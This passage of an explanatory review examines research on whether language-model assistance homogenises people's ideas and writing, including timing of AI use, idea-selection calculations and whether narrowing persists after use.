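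After the release, the words in the essays became more varied while the ideas became less varied, a combination Moon and colleagues call "semantic disjunction". Sentences within an essay became closer in meaning, and so did whole essays. The changes were widespread but strongest among applicants from minority groups.

Both human and AI raters nonetheless judged the later essays more creative. They seem to have given more weight to the variety of words than to the loss of variety in ideas, even when they considered many essays together. This gives less reason to expect that readers will notice sameness and reward people who avoid it.

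Other things changed between the earlier and later essays. The Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions may have affected what subsequent applicants chose to write about, particularly those from minority groups. To test whether AI caused the change, Moon and colleagues ran three controlled experiments, in which some of the participants were applicants from the main study. Using AI produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas. AI therefore probably caused at least part of the change, but we can't tell from the experiments how large a part.

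Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, seem to report the reverse: style converges while meaning stays the same. They analyzed more than 880,000 texts from seven collections. They scored the complexity of each text in three of these collections (Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers) and tracked the variance of the scores from month to month. In all three, variance fell faster after ChatGPT's release than the earlier trend would predict.

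The timing fits an effect of AI but doesn't prove one. The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, and did so nearly three times as fast afterward. The share of texts that a detector labelled as AI-written predicted later falls in variance for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result comes from fitting about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern.

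In a more controlled test, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Variance in complexity mostly fell, by 21% to 50% in the results the researchers highlight, but Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied when told to fix their grammar.

The rewritten texts seemed to keep their meaning. Across all seven collections, 87% of the similarity scores between an original and its rewritten version were above 0.95. Even scores this high need a baseline, because in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used OpenAI embeddings, unassisted stories had an average similarity of 0.83 to GPT-4 ideas that their writers had never seen.

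The two studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because they measured different aspects of wording. Each text can have a richer vocabulary even as the texts become more alike. Suppose three writers use 40, 55 and 70 different words in every hundred, and that with AI they use 68, 70 and 72. The average rises from 55 to 70, so the typical text has a more varied vocabulary, but the gap between the highest and lowest counts shrinks from 30 to 4, which makes the writers much harder to tell apart.

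The rewriting test could not have found the effect on ideas that Moon and colleagues found, because each text already had its plot or argument before a model edited it, and the instructions were only to rephrase or polish. College applicants, however, could ask a model what to write about. Someone who writes a design proposal and then has ChatGPT tidy the prose is like Sourati's writers. Ana asked for ideas before she sketched anything, so she is more like an applicant who asks for a topic.

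### When the aim is to find the best idea

A narrower range of solutions isn't a loss in itself. Someone who needs one decent way to get shopping upstairs loses nothing if thousands of strangers use the same method. The range matters more to a company that collects many ideas and develops only the best. According to Terwiesch and colleagues, the quality of that best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, and how much their quality varies.

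A model could raise the average while reducing the variation. To see how the two might trade off, suppose that the quality of idea $i$ is

$$Q_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average quality and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. $Z$ is luck that all the ideas share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck specific to idea $i$. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation in quality between any two ideas is then $r$.

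For the shopping brief, $Z$ could be how the neighbours feel about equipment on the stairs. If they hate it, every device suffers. Shared luck moves all the ideas up or down together, so having more ideas to choose from doesn't help with it. Only the separate luck gives the company something to select, and the expected quality of the best of $n$ ideas is

$$E[\text{best}] = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-r}\;m(n)$$

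where $m(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

In this hypothetical example, using a model raises average quality by 0.3 standard deviations and raises $r$ from 0 to 0.2. The table gives the expected quality of the best idea, in standard deviations above the unassisted average. The last column gives the value of $r$ with the model that would cancel out the gain in average quality.

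| Number of ideas | Best idea without the model | Best idea with the model | Correlation that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.68 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.54 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.20 | 0.18 |

With ten ideas, the model is clearly worth using. With 100 it makes almost no difference, and with 1,000 it does slight harm. The gain becomes a loss at about 270 ideas. The higher average adds the same 0.3 however many ideas there are, but the lost variation does more harm as the search gets longer, because a long search depends on rare, exceptional ideas.

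These numbers are illustrative. A gain of 0.3 is near the lower of the two pooled estimates of how much AI improves creative work. With the higher estimate, 0.54, the model would still help at 1,000 ideas and would stop helping only at a few million. The value of 0.2 for $r$ is an assumption.

### Similar descriptions, different quality

The $r$ in this calculation is correlation in quality, and cosine similarity is not a valid substitute. Two trolleys can have nearly identical descriptions but differ greatly in quality because one has wheels that jam on the edge of a step. A pulley in the stairwell and a basket on the handrail have quite different descriptions, but both are useless if the landlord bans fixtures in the stairwell.

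Terwiesch and colleagues compared the text of 200 product ideas from students and 200 from GPT-4, and asked college-age people how likely they would be to buy each product. GPT-4's ideas were much more alike as text, but their ratings varied about as much as the students' and were higher on average. Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's ideas from the same prompt, and 49.3% when the prompt also included six successful ideas from earlier classes.

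The expected spread in quality within one batch of ideas is about $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$, the factor that multiplies $m(n)$ in the formula. If two batches have equal spreads, the one with the higher average should have the better top idea, however many ideas the company collects. GPT-4's ideas did take 35 of the 40 highest places, and the students' ideas took five. With equal spreads and normal distributions, this result implies that GPT-4's average was about one standard deviation higher, a far bigger advantage than the 0.3 in the example.

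GPT-4's writing style doesn't seem to explain the result. Having a model rewrite the students' ideas in that style raised purchase intent by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4's ideas were rated slightly less novel, averaging about 36–37% compared with 40.6% for the students' ideas.

However, only about 20 people rated each idea, so part of the spread in the average ratings is noise, which could hide a real difference in how much quality varies. A single batch also can't reveal luck shared by all its ideas, because that luck shifts the whole average. The study compared GPT-4 on its own with students from 2021, so it doesn't show what happens to the best idea when a hundred designers each work with a model.

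### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that a model improves every idea by the same amount, but Doshi and Hauser found that weaker writers improved a great deal and the most creative ones hardly at all. This pattern is less useful to a company looking for an exceptional idea, because if a model turns poor ideas into fair ones and leaves the best unchanged, the average rises but the best of 1,000 ideas is no better than before.

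The formula also assumes that the company can tell which idea is best. Suppose instead that its judgements correlate only 0.5 with true quality within the batch. The expected true quality of the idea it picks becomes

$$\mu + 0.5\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}\;m(n)$$

With 1,000 ideas, that comes to 1.62 without the model and 1.75 with it, so the small loss in the table becomes a gain. A company that is bad at choosing ideas can't make much use of a wide range, and it benefits more from a higher average. The same model could therefore help one company and hurt another, even if both have the same brief and number of ideas.

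There may not be a single best idea, either. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, argues that a varied set of ideas can serve a wider range of customers. Someone with a bad shoulder can't use the backpack frame, even if everyone else rates it highly. Rejected ideas can also become useful later. The article's example is the "failed" adhesive that was later used on Post-it Notes, which would have scored badly if judged only as a glue.

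The article also describes an experiment in which people proposed ways to reuse waste. One person working with AI often beat a crowd working without it on overall quality and on financial and environmental value. The crowd's ideas were more novel and included most of the highly unusual ones, such as an interlocking brick made from foundry dust and waste plastic. A city that needs a sound recycling plan by next month would probably choose the person with AI, but an investor who can fund twenty risky ideas might prefer the crowd.

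Competition creates a further loss that no single company would see in its own results. If thirty companies each consult a model, and each correctly picks the stair-climbing trolley as the best idea on its list, they will have to share the customers for that one product.

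## Does it matter whether the model is consulted first or later?

People who write down some ideas before they consult a language model end up with lists that are less like the model's suggestions, but not necessarily more varied. Two experiments randomly assigned people to early or late use, and neither found a significant difference in how varied their ideas were. In design work, early use has led to better-rated results.

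### Three ideas before the model

Qin and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to comparing Ana with Ben. They asked 60 people online to list reasons for a health claim, either that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions or that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. The reasons had to be logical but didn't have to be true. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write and save three ideas before opening it. Participants could use ready-made prompts that requested four ideas at a time, change those prompts, or write their own.

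Model-first lists overlapped more with GPT-4's suggestions, scoring 0.899 on average compared with 0.648 for person-first lists (d = 0.747, p = 0.006). The paper gives a t statistic of 4.778 for this comparison, which looks like a slip. This statistic is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, and the reported averages and standard deviations give

$$t = \frac{0.899-0.648}{\sqrt{0.404^2/30+0.250^2/30}} \approx 2.9$$

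A value of 2.9 fits the reported p-value and effect size, so the slip doesn't affect the conclusion.

Model-first participants also listed fewer ideas, 3.87 on average compared with 5.57, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.063). Person-first participants worked longer, about 11.9 minutes compared with 9.6. At the model-first group's pace, the extra time would account for around half of the extra ideas.

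Individual diversity did not differ significantly (p = 0.189). The sign of the test statistic implies that model-first lists were, if anything, slightly more varied, whereas concerns about early use would predict less variety. But with 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Qin and colleagues didn't compare different people's lists, so the experiment provides no evidence about collective diversity.

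### Lower overlap is partly built in

Person-first participants wrote at least three ideas before they saw anything from GPT-4. Unless they revised those ideas later, any resemblance to its suggestions was a coincidence. These early ideas lower the average overlap for the whole list, even if GPT-4 influences the later ideas as strongly as it influences the model-first group.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that ideas written with GPT-4 available score 0.899 in both groups. An average person-first list has three earlier ideas and 2.57 later ones. If the earlier ideas score $x$, the list's average matches the observed one when

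$$\frac{3x + 2.57 \times 0.899}{5.57} = 0.648$$

which gives $x \approx 0.43$. So if ideas that people wrote alone scored about 0.43, the whole gap would appear without any difference in how the two groups thought once they had GPT-4. A fairer test would leave out the first three ideas and compare only what people wrote after they had access.

People who relied on GPT-4 from the start may well have asked it for more suggestions, which could also widen the gap because this overlap score rises with the number of suggestions. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each of four suggestions scores 0.6 (the square root of 4 × 0.3²), but it scores 0.85 if the participant asks for four more that are equally similar to the idea.

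Borrowed phrasing may add to the gap, because the main score counts shared words. One model-first participant said the suggestions "were similar to ideas I was already thinking of". But wording probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern using embeddings.

The early ideas still have value. Ben's pulley adds an idea to his page, however reading the model's list affects his thinking afterward.

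The order had a clearer effect on how people felt about their work. On seven-point scales, person-first participants rated their ownership of the ideas at 4.99, compared with 3.97 in the model-first group, and their autonomy at 4.40, compared with 3.42. Model-first participants' confidence in their own creativity fell from 5.09 to 4.63 during the session, while the other group's hardly changed.

Qin and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests that participants who consulted the model later produced more ideas with less overlap because they felt greater autonomy and ownership. That would support the suggestion that people explore less when the ideas don't feel like their own. But the researchers randomised only the timing, so the causation could run the other way, with people feeling that a list is theirs because they wrote most of it.

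### Early and late access in product design

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested timing in a larger experiment. They asked 148 teams of three students to design products or services that combined two everyday things, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. Each team spent 15 minutes generating ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final check.

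The researchers randomly assigned some teams to use the language model DeepSeek V3.2 only while generating ideas, and others to use it only while selecting them. Other teams had it throughout, had no AI, or had early access with a warning below every reply. Four experts, who did not know which teams had used AI, then rated the proposals mainly for originality.

| | Early access | Late access | No AI |
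|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas in the team's notes when selection began | 19.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Ideas in those notes that didn't match the model's output | 1.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Share of the final text that matched earlier material | 71% | 5% | 22% |
| Proposals submitted | 2.87 | 3.63 | 2.10 |
| Expert rating of creativity | 4.88 | 4.52 | 4.39 |

Early access gave teams five times as many ideas to choose from, but they wrote down only a third as many of their own. Teams may have had some of the missing ideas anyway, since an idea that matched the model's output counted as the model's. The notes also leave out anything people mentioned in the team chat but didn't write down. Even so, we would expect this result if people search less when they already have a long list.

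Whether teams got access to AI early or late made no detectable difference to the range of their final designs. The ideas within a submission were about equally varied in both groups (p = 0.78), and slightly more varied than in submissions made without AI. Early-access submissions were also no more similar to other teams' submissions than late-access ones (p = 0.754), and neither group differed significantly from the teams without AI.

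That is evidence against a large effect of early use on collective diversity, but the test could easily have missed a smaller one. The similarity score compares strings of characters, so it could rate two descriptions of the same product as different because they use different words. It also compares each submission with all the others for the same pair of objects, regardless of when those teams had access. If early-access teams converged only with each other, the other teams' submissions would dilute the effect. There were also only about ten early-access teams for each pair of objects.

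### Working alone first didn't save the early ideas

Teams with late access first worked for 15 minutes without a model, much as Ben did. Once they could use it, only 11% of their earlier ideas reappeared in the submission, compared with 32% for teams that never had AI. Rewording doesn't seem to explain this, because a check with embeddings, which can recognise paraphrases, gave a similar result.

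This complicates the case for thinking first. Qin and colleagues asked for as many ideas as possible, so their participants had no reason to delete the early ones. Huang and colleagues' teams had to choose what to submit, and the model gave them finished-looking alternatives just as they were choosing. If Ben thinks first, he may write down a wider range of solutions and still hand in one from the model's list. Experts rated proposals that originated before the selection stage about the same as those that originated later, so the abandoned ideas weren't obviously bad.

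Late-access teams also used the model to resume their search for ideas. On average, 29% of their requests were for new ideas, compared with 11% for teams with continuous access during the same 15 minutes. Teams with continuous access already had plenty of ideas by then and mostly asked the model to develop them. Their final proposals scored 4.87, almost the same as those of teams with only early access.

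### Why early access scored higher

Early-access proposals scored 0.36 points higher than late-access ones (g = 0.62, p = 0.018). Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to choice, because a team can select better ideas from a long list than from a short one. If $M_2(n)$ is the expected average of the best two of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of idea quality, the expected gain from having 20 ideas instead of four is

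$$\sigma\,[M_2(20)-M_2(4)] = 0.473 \times (1.64-0.66) \approx 0.46$$

This is close to the observed advantage of early access over no AI, which was 0.49 points. But the calculation assumes that teams always recognise the best ideas, that the model's ideas are as good as their own, and that the quality of each idea is independent of the others. The last assumption may not hold, because a model's ideas may share strengths and weaknesses. If the quality of the 20 ideas had a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example of a company choosing its best idea, the expected gain would fall to about 0.38. So a long list can still help a team even if its ideas are somewhat alike.

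The difference in ratings is less certain than the difference in the number of ideas. The four experts agreed with each other only modestly. When ten language models applied the same scoring rules, they gave early- and late-access submissions similar ratings. The p-value also rises to 0.086 under a strict correction for the number of comparisons. We should probably trust the experts more than the models, but another panel of experts might find a smaller effect.

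The early and late groups used DeepSeek with different built-in instructions, as well as at different times. It was instructed to provide as many ideas as possible during the first stage, and to refine ideas and help choose between them during the second.

Ben didn't quite have late access either, because he consulted the model while he was still collecting ideas. Huang and colleagues argue that the important question is whether suggestions arrive before or after a team chooses what to develop. That would make their results compatible with those of Qin and colleagues, whose participants all used GPT-4 before making that choice. But every team in the product-design experiment began selecting ideas after 15 minutes, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of having already chosen from that of having less time left.

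### Help with ideas or with execution

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, published in *Information Systems Research*, reports two experiments in which researchers randomly assigned participants to use an image generator for ideation only, for implementation only (refining a chosen idea into a finished design), for both stages, or for neither. In the first experiment, 192 students, including 84 design majors, used Stable Diffusion to make a poster promoting a rural county. In the second, 120 professional designers used Midjourney V6.1 to advertise a local farm product.

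AI improved the early work. At the end of ideation, students who had AI only for that stage scored 1.3 points higher for novelty on a seven-point scale than students without AI, and the gain among professionals was 2.7 points. Designers with AI also tried more ideas before choosing. Professionals with AI tried an average of 3.67, compared with 1.85 for those without it, although both groups usually carried just one idea into the next stage.

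The paper interprets these results as a reduction in fixation. People who try more ideas may well be less stuck on the first one, but the count doesn't show whether the additional ideas differed in kind, since someone could try four posters with the same mountain on them. When Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues sorted sketches by type, they found that Midjourney probably reduced the variety within each person's sketches.

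AI was less useful for implementation, at least for trained designers. Students from other subjects improved the novelty of their posters more with AI than without it. Design majors who used AI gained little and took 57% longer than those who didn't. Professionals also took about 15 minutes longer with AI, without a significant gain in novelty. Their screen recordings show that they made more revisions, which the researchers attribute to a clash between the generator's methods and the designers' established routines.

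We can estimate the effect on the finished designs by adding the gain at the end of ideation to the change during implementation, both relative to designers without AI:

| AI available for | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation only | 1.32 − 0.32 = 1.00 | 2.71 − 1.08 = 1.63 |
| Implementation only | 0.03 + 0.47 = 0.50 | 0.28 + 0.60 = 0.88 |

In both experiments, early access was associated with roughly twice the advantage in novelty, which agrees with the ratings in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Designers lost some of the gain during implementation, partly because a sketch that already scores well has less room to improve.

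Neither experiment tested whether AI made different designers' work more alike, and neither included a group that sketched alone for part of the ideation stage and then used AI for the rest. The experiments show that AI can be more useful for finding an idea than for finishing one, but not whether Ana should sketch first.

### Early use is not the same as handing over the decisions

Ana asked the model early, but she also took the first trolley on the list and stopped looking for alternatives. If her range of solutions was narrow, asking early might not be the reason. She could have asked just as early, rejected all five ideas and used them only to see what to avoid.

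*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) helps separate using AI early from handing decisions over to it. In the study, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI and, on another day, a second one with ChatGPT 3.5. For the second story, the researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working. Some students planned the story themselves, then had ChatGPT draft and edit it. Others shared every stage with ChatGPT, from the first idea to the final edit. For the rest, ChatGPT led every stage, and students could only approve or reject what it produced.

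| Way of working | Story similarity | Genre similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Student planned, ChatGPT drafted and edited | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Student and ChatGPT shared every stage | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| ChatGPT led every stage | 0.779 | 0.592 |

Story similarity measures how similar each story is to the average of the others in its group, as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. All differences between these scores were statistically significant.

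ChatGPT was involved from the start both when students shared the work with it and when it led, so early use alone can't explain the gap of 0.036 between these two groups. The gap reflects how much of the work and how many of the decisions students handed over. Sharing the decisions seems to have kept the stories more varied, even though ChatGPT helped find the first idea.

Early use may still have had some effect. Stories were 0.033 more alike when students shared every stage with ChatGPT than when they planned alone. But students who shared every stage could also help write the sentences, while those who planned alone had to leave the drafting to ChatGPT. This should have made the shared stories less alike in wording, so the gap may understate the effect of involving ChatGPT in the planning.

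Nearly half of the total increase in similarity, 0.063 out of 0.132, appeared even when students did all the planning. Some of this increase probably comes from ChatGPT's prose style. The comparison with unassisted stories is also weaker than the others. Every student wrote without AI on the first day and with it on the second, so practice, tiredness or boredom could have changed the second set of stories. Comparisons between the three groups that used ChatGPT don't have this problem, because all three wrote with it on the second day.

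Genre similarity rose only when ChatGPT led, but this may not mean that students who keep control avoid homogenisation of content, because the genre score partly depends on how many genres each story has. GPT-4o assigned every story to one or more of nine genres, with an average of 4.07 for stories where ChatGPT led and 3.45 for unassisted ones. If each story had $k$ genres picked at random, the average cosine similarity between two stories' genre lists would be $k/9$, which is 0.38 for the unassisted average and 0.45 for the ChatGPT-led one. That difference is about as large as the observed increase. However, shared stories also had slightly more genres than unassisted ones, and their genre similarity did not rise, so the number of genres can't fully explain the results.

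The instructions were deliberately strict. When ChatGPT led, students could not add their own ideas at any stage, which is more extreme than what most people do. Hosanagar and Ahn describe this group as a cautionary case. Relative to what the same students had written without AI, its stories also received lower ratings than the shared ones, and the strict division of work saved no time.

Design work may not follow the pattern found in short-story writing. Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that product development also has an early stage that sets the direction, but they call for direct tests before their findings are applied to other kinds of work. A designer might discover while building a trolley that it can't turn on the landing, and go back to the pulley. Letting the model make the first decision would matter less if later work regularly forced people to reconsider it.

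### Heavy use and light consultation

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared people who had a model write much of their text with people who used it sparingly. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and gave the other 45 no access.

Of the 55 participants with access to the model, 28 were light users, meaning they reported that it had generated less than 40% of their text. The researchers checked these reports against the chat records. On a plot of the essays' embeddings, light users' essays were spread out like the unassisted ones, while heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster. Heavy use was also associated with a 69% increase in the proportion of essays that took a neutral position on the question.

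The researchers randomised access, but people chose how much to use the model. Those with strong views about money may have wanted to write for themselves, while those with little to say may have let the model do it. If so, the two groups' essays would have differed even without AI. The plot also compresses hundreds of numbers into two dimensions with a method that doesn't reliably preserve distances, so the tightness of a cluster isn't a good measure of similarity. The result fits the idea that handing over the writing matters more than consulting a model, but it provides no evidence about timing because both heavy and light users had access throughout.

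A second part of the paper is relevant to late use. Abdulhai and colleagues took first drafts of 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the drafts using feedback from human experts. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning only slightly and in different directions. The models' revisions changed it more and tended to shift it in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

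A model can make work more alike even when people have finished a draft without it. Sourati and colleagues found that rewritten texts stayed very close to the originals, but a small shift that every text shares can still make a collection more uniform. No writer was there to reject the models' edits in that study, so someone who uses a model late but checks every change might avoid much of the shift.

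Huang (2025) avoided the problem of people choosing how much to use ChatGPT by assigning them to different levels of use, in two experiments with 139 business professionals and 319 working adults. Moderate use led to the most creative work. Because the outcome was a judgement of creativity, the experiments don't show whether moderate users' ideas were less alike.

Who leads the conversation may matter too. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared several ways of interacting with a model and found that idea diversity differed between them (p < 0.001). Ideas from the model-led mode were better than the control group's. A model can lead a conversation without making the decisions, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with Hosanagar and Ahn's results. Co-Ideator, for example, leads by asking questions, so much of the material still comes from the designer.

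### What the order changes by itself

The associative-memory account suggests why an effect of order on diversity might be hard to find. If reading about a trolley makes other ideas harder to recall, Ben still has the ideas he wrote down beforehand, but his search afterwards should narrow about as much as Ana's. This fits the lower overlap in Qin and colleagues' experiment and the late-access teams whose final designs drew little on their earlier work.

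Current evidence is clearer that order affects which ideas people write down than that it affects how varied those ideas are. Ben's twenty minutes alone can add a solution that the model wouldn't have suggested. Nobody has shown that working alone first makes him think more widely afterwards, or that a group of designers working this way will produce a wider range of final designs. For rated quality in design, the results favour having AI available while people are still looking for ideas, but the comparison was with access after they had begun to choose or refine them.

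*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) recommends that people remain the main source of ideas and that AI contribute its own only when a group runs out, becomes fixated or falls silent for a long time. In the first stage, AI should check facts and hint at areas to explore instead of offering solutions. This guidance is sensible for keeping people in control, but it doesn't come from an experiment that randomised whether people consulted AI first or later.

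A better test would separately vary when designers consult the model and whether they must use its suggestions. Half of the designers would consult it immediately and half after ten minutes, while still generating ideas. The model would get the same instructions both times. Within each half, some designers would have to develop one of the model's suggestions, while others could develop any idea they liked. The researchers would then compare the ideas designers added after seeing the suggestions, as well as the final designs.

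An experiment comparing the two orders would have to be much larger than the existing ones. In de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis, the average effect of AI on similarity was about a third of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between the orders. If changing the order made only half as much difference as using AI at all, they would need about 560 in each group.

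## Does the narrowing last once people stop using the model?

Some evidence suggests that the narrowing lasts, but the only test made more than a few minutes after people stopped using the model involved 61 students. Half of them used GPT-4 during one week. A month later, their answers to a creativity test were more alike than those of the students who had always worked alone, and their advantage in rated creativity had mostly gone. A larger experiment tested people within minutes of using a model. It found narrowing among those who had received coaching from the model, but no clear sign of it among those who had received ideas.

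### Ten minutes later or next month

Researchers could look for an after-effect later in the same task, in a new task in the same session, or days or weeks afterwards. The timing matters because a suggestion may fade from a designer's memory within a month, whereas a habit could take weeks to form and as long to lose.

The evidence on whether the narrowing lasts within the same task is indirect. In Huang and colleagues' product-design experiment, the early-access teams had DeepSeek for the first 15 minutes and worked without it for another 25. Most of their final text still matched material from the first stage, but they had that material in front of them, so this isn't evidence that their thinking had narrowed. A better test would also take away the model's suggestions and ask people to keep looking for solutions. Kohn and Smith did something similar with ideas that seemed to come from another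 student, and found that the narrowing continued into the second half of the session unless people took a five-minute break.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* covers a new task in the same session, while Liu and colleagues tested people days and weeks later.

### Five days with GPT-4

Liu and colleagues had students come to a lab on seven consecutive days and do two new tasks each day. In the alternative uses task, the students had three minutes to list uses for an object such as a pen or a brick. In the other task, they had as long as they liked to propose new features for a product such as virtual-reality glasses. Thirty-one students, chosen at random, used GPT-4 on days 2 to 6, while the other 30 worked alone. Everybody worked alone on days 1 and 7. In a follow-up survey a month later, which the paper calls day 30, the students listed uses for a sponge without ChatGPT, but had no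 product task.

Students' lists of uses scored much higher for novelty while they had GPT-4, averaging 39.8 on day 6, compared with 14.8 for students without it. Each score is a sum over all the ideas on a list, so longer lists tend to score higher. On day 7, when nobody had GPT-4, the same two groups averaged 17.6 and 13.0, and the difference was no longer quite significant (p = 0.053).

Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity fell back to its normal level. That is broadly right, but two of their t-tests were exceptions. Former users' product ideas scored higher for usefulness on day 7 (p = 0.021), and their uses for a sponge scored higher for novelty on day 30 (p = 0.038). The researchers ran 11 of these tests on the unassisted work after day 6, so one or two significant results could easily be due to chance. But an experiment of this size would often miss a difference of half a standard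 deviation, so some of the benefit may have lasted.

The raters also counted how many categories of use each student listed, a simple measure of individual diversity. On day 4, students with GPT-4 covered 9.8 categories on average and the others 6.1. On day 7, the averages were 5.7 for former users and 5.8 for the others, and on day 30 they were 5.4 and 4.3. So former users showed no sign of a narrower individual range.

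The evidence for lasting narrowing comes from comparisons between students. Liu and colleagues turned the answers into embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity between them:

| Task and day | Always worked alone | GPT-4 group |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses, day 1 (nobody had GPT-4) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Alternative uses, average of days 2 to 6 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Alternative uses, day 7 (nobody had GPT-4) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
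| Alternative uses, day 30 (nobody had GPT-4) | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Product features, day 1 (nobody had GPT-4) | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Product features, average of days 2 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Product features, day 7 (nobody had GPT-4) | 0.60 | 0.62 |

On the alternative uses task, the gap in similarity on day 7 was about a quarter of its average over days 2 to 6, and on day 30 it was a little under half that average. On the product task, which is closer to design, about a fifth of the gap remained on day 7. These differences are small compared with the effect of the object, since similarity among students who never used GPT-4 ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the day's object.

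### How solid is the gap after a month?

In their text, Liu and colleagues give a p-value of 0.001 or less for the gap on day 30, but none for the gaps on day 7. They don't explain how their test handled pairs of answers that share a student. If it treated those pairs as independent, the result is much less certain than the p-value suggests.

A second measure seems to support the first. The researchers compressed the embeddings into a two-dimensional plot and drew an ellipse around each group's answers. For the alternative uses task, the two ellipses had the same area on day 7 (0.22). On day 30, the former users' ellipse was about a third smaller (0.15 compared with 0.23). But both measures were calculated from the same answers, so the second can't rule out a fluke in those answers.

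The ellipses also don't seem very reliable. On the first product task, their area was 0.15 for students who would later use GPT-4 and 0.31 for the others. This difference is larger than the one on day 30, and it appeared before any students received GPT-4 in the experiment.

The gap was wider after a month than after a day, which is also odd because most after-effects fade. Students listed uses for a different object each time, so the sponge they were given after a month may simply have revealed more of the difference.

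List length could explain part of the gap. Former users covered about one more category each on day 30, which suggests they wrote longer lists, and Liu and Shu showed that longer texts can score as more similar. This would matter if the researchers compared whole lists instead of single ideas. They don't describe any correction for length.

Some former users may also have had ChatGPT open, because the final test was a survey and not a lab session. We can estimate how many it would take. On days 2 to 6, GPT-4 raised the average similarity between two students by about 0.13. Suppose that a share $q$ of the former users secretly used it for the sponge task, that nobody in the other group did, and that only pairs in which both students used it became more alike. The average then rises by

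$$0.13\,q^2$$

A gap of 0.06 would require $q$ to be about 0.68, or 21 of the 31 students. Secret use could have contributed to the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

Students' use of ChatGPT outside the lab between the tests is a more likely problem. Those who had just spent five days using GPT-4 may have kept using it for their own work, perhaps more than the others did. Part of the gap would then come from recent use rather than from the sessions a month earlier. The paper doesn't report how much either group used ChatGPT outside the lab.

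### Ideas or coaching, followed by a round alone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* reports two experiments with 1,100 people in total. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their analysis plan beforehand. In the first, 460 people had two minutes per object to list creative uses for three objects, such as a tire or a shoe. One group had no help. Another group, like Ana, had suggestions almost from the start, because seven ideas from GPT-4o appeared five seconds after each object did.

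The remaining group saw seven strategies for coming up with ideas. GPT-4o based these on SCAMPER, a checklist of ways to change an existing thing, such as combining it with something else. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute to take their minds off the task, and then listed uses for a new object without help.

| In the round without help | People who had seen ideas | People who had seen strategies |
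|---|---|---|
| Originality | No detectable difference (p = 1.000) | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| Individual diversity | No detectable difference (p = 0.747) | Lower (p = 0.017) |
| Collective diversity | No lasting loss | Lower, with no p-value given |

(All comparisons are with people who never had help. The number of ideas didn't differ significantly between the groups.)

The people who had seen ideas were in the situation most like Ana's, and their results are mildly reassuring. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, which is the average effect de Rooij and Biskjaer found, mainly in work done with AI. An effect that lasts after people stop using AI would probably be weaker, so this experiment could have missed it.

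There may also have been little effect to carry over. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's ideas scored about half a point higher for originality than the ideas people submitted after seeing them. If people had copied them, their scores should have been closer to the model's. Collective diversity was also about the same in every group while the help was on the screen.

The later result for the strategies group is harder to interpret because the paper describes it as persistent homogenisation, but this group's ideas weren't detectably more alike across people in the assisted rounds. The researchers measured collective diversity with 150 simulated groups of seven ideas, but they drew every group from the same people's ideas, so the repeated draws add no new evidence. The finding on individual diversity is firmer, since each person's ideas were less varied both with the strategies and afterwards.

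A plausible explanation is that people kept applying the same few strategies. The researchers compared each new idea with the most similar idea the same person had listed for an earlier object. New ideas resembled earlier ones more in the strategies group than among people without help, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

### Help with puzzles that have one answer

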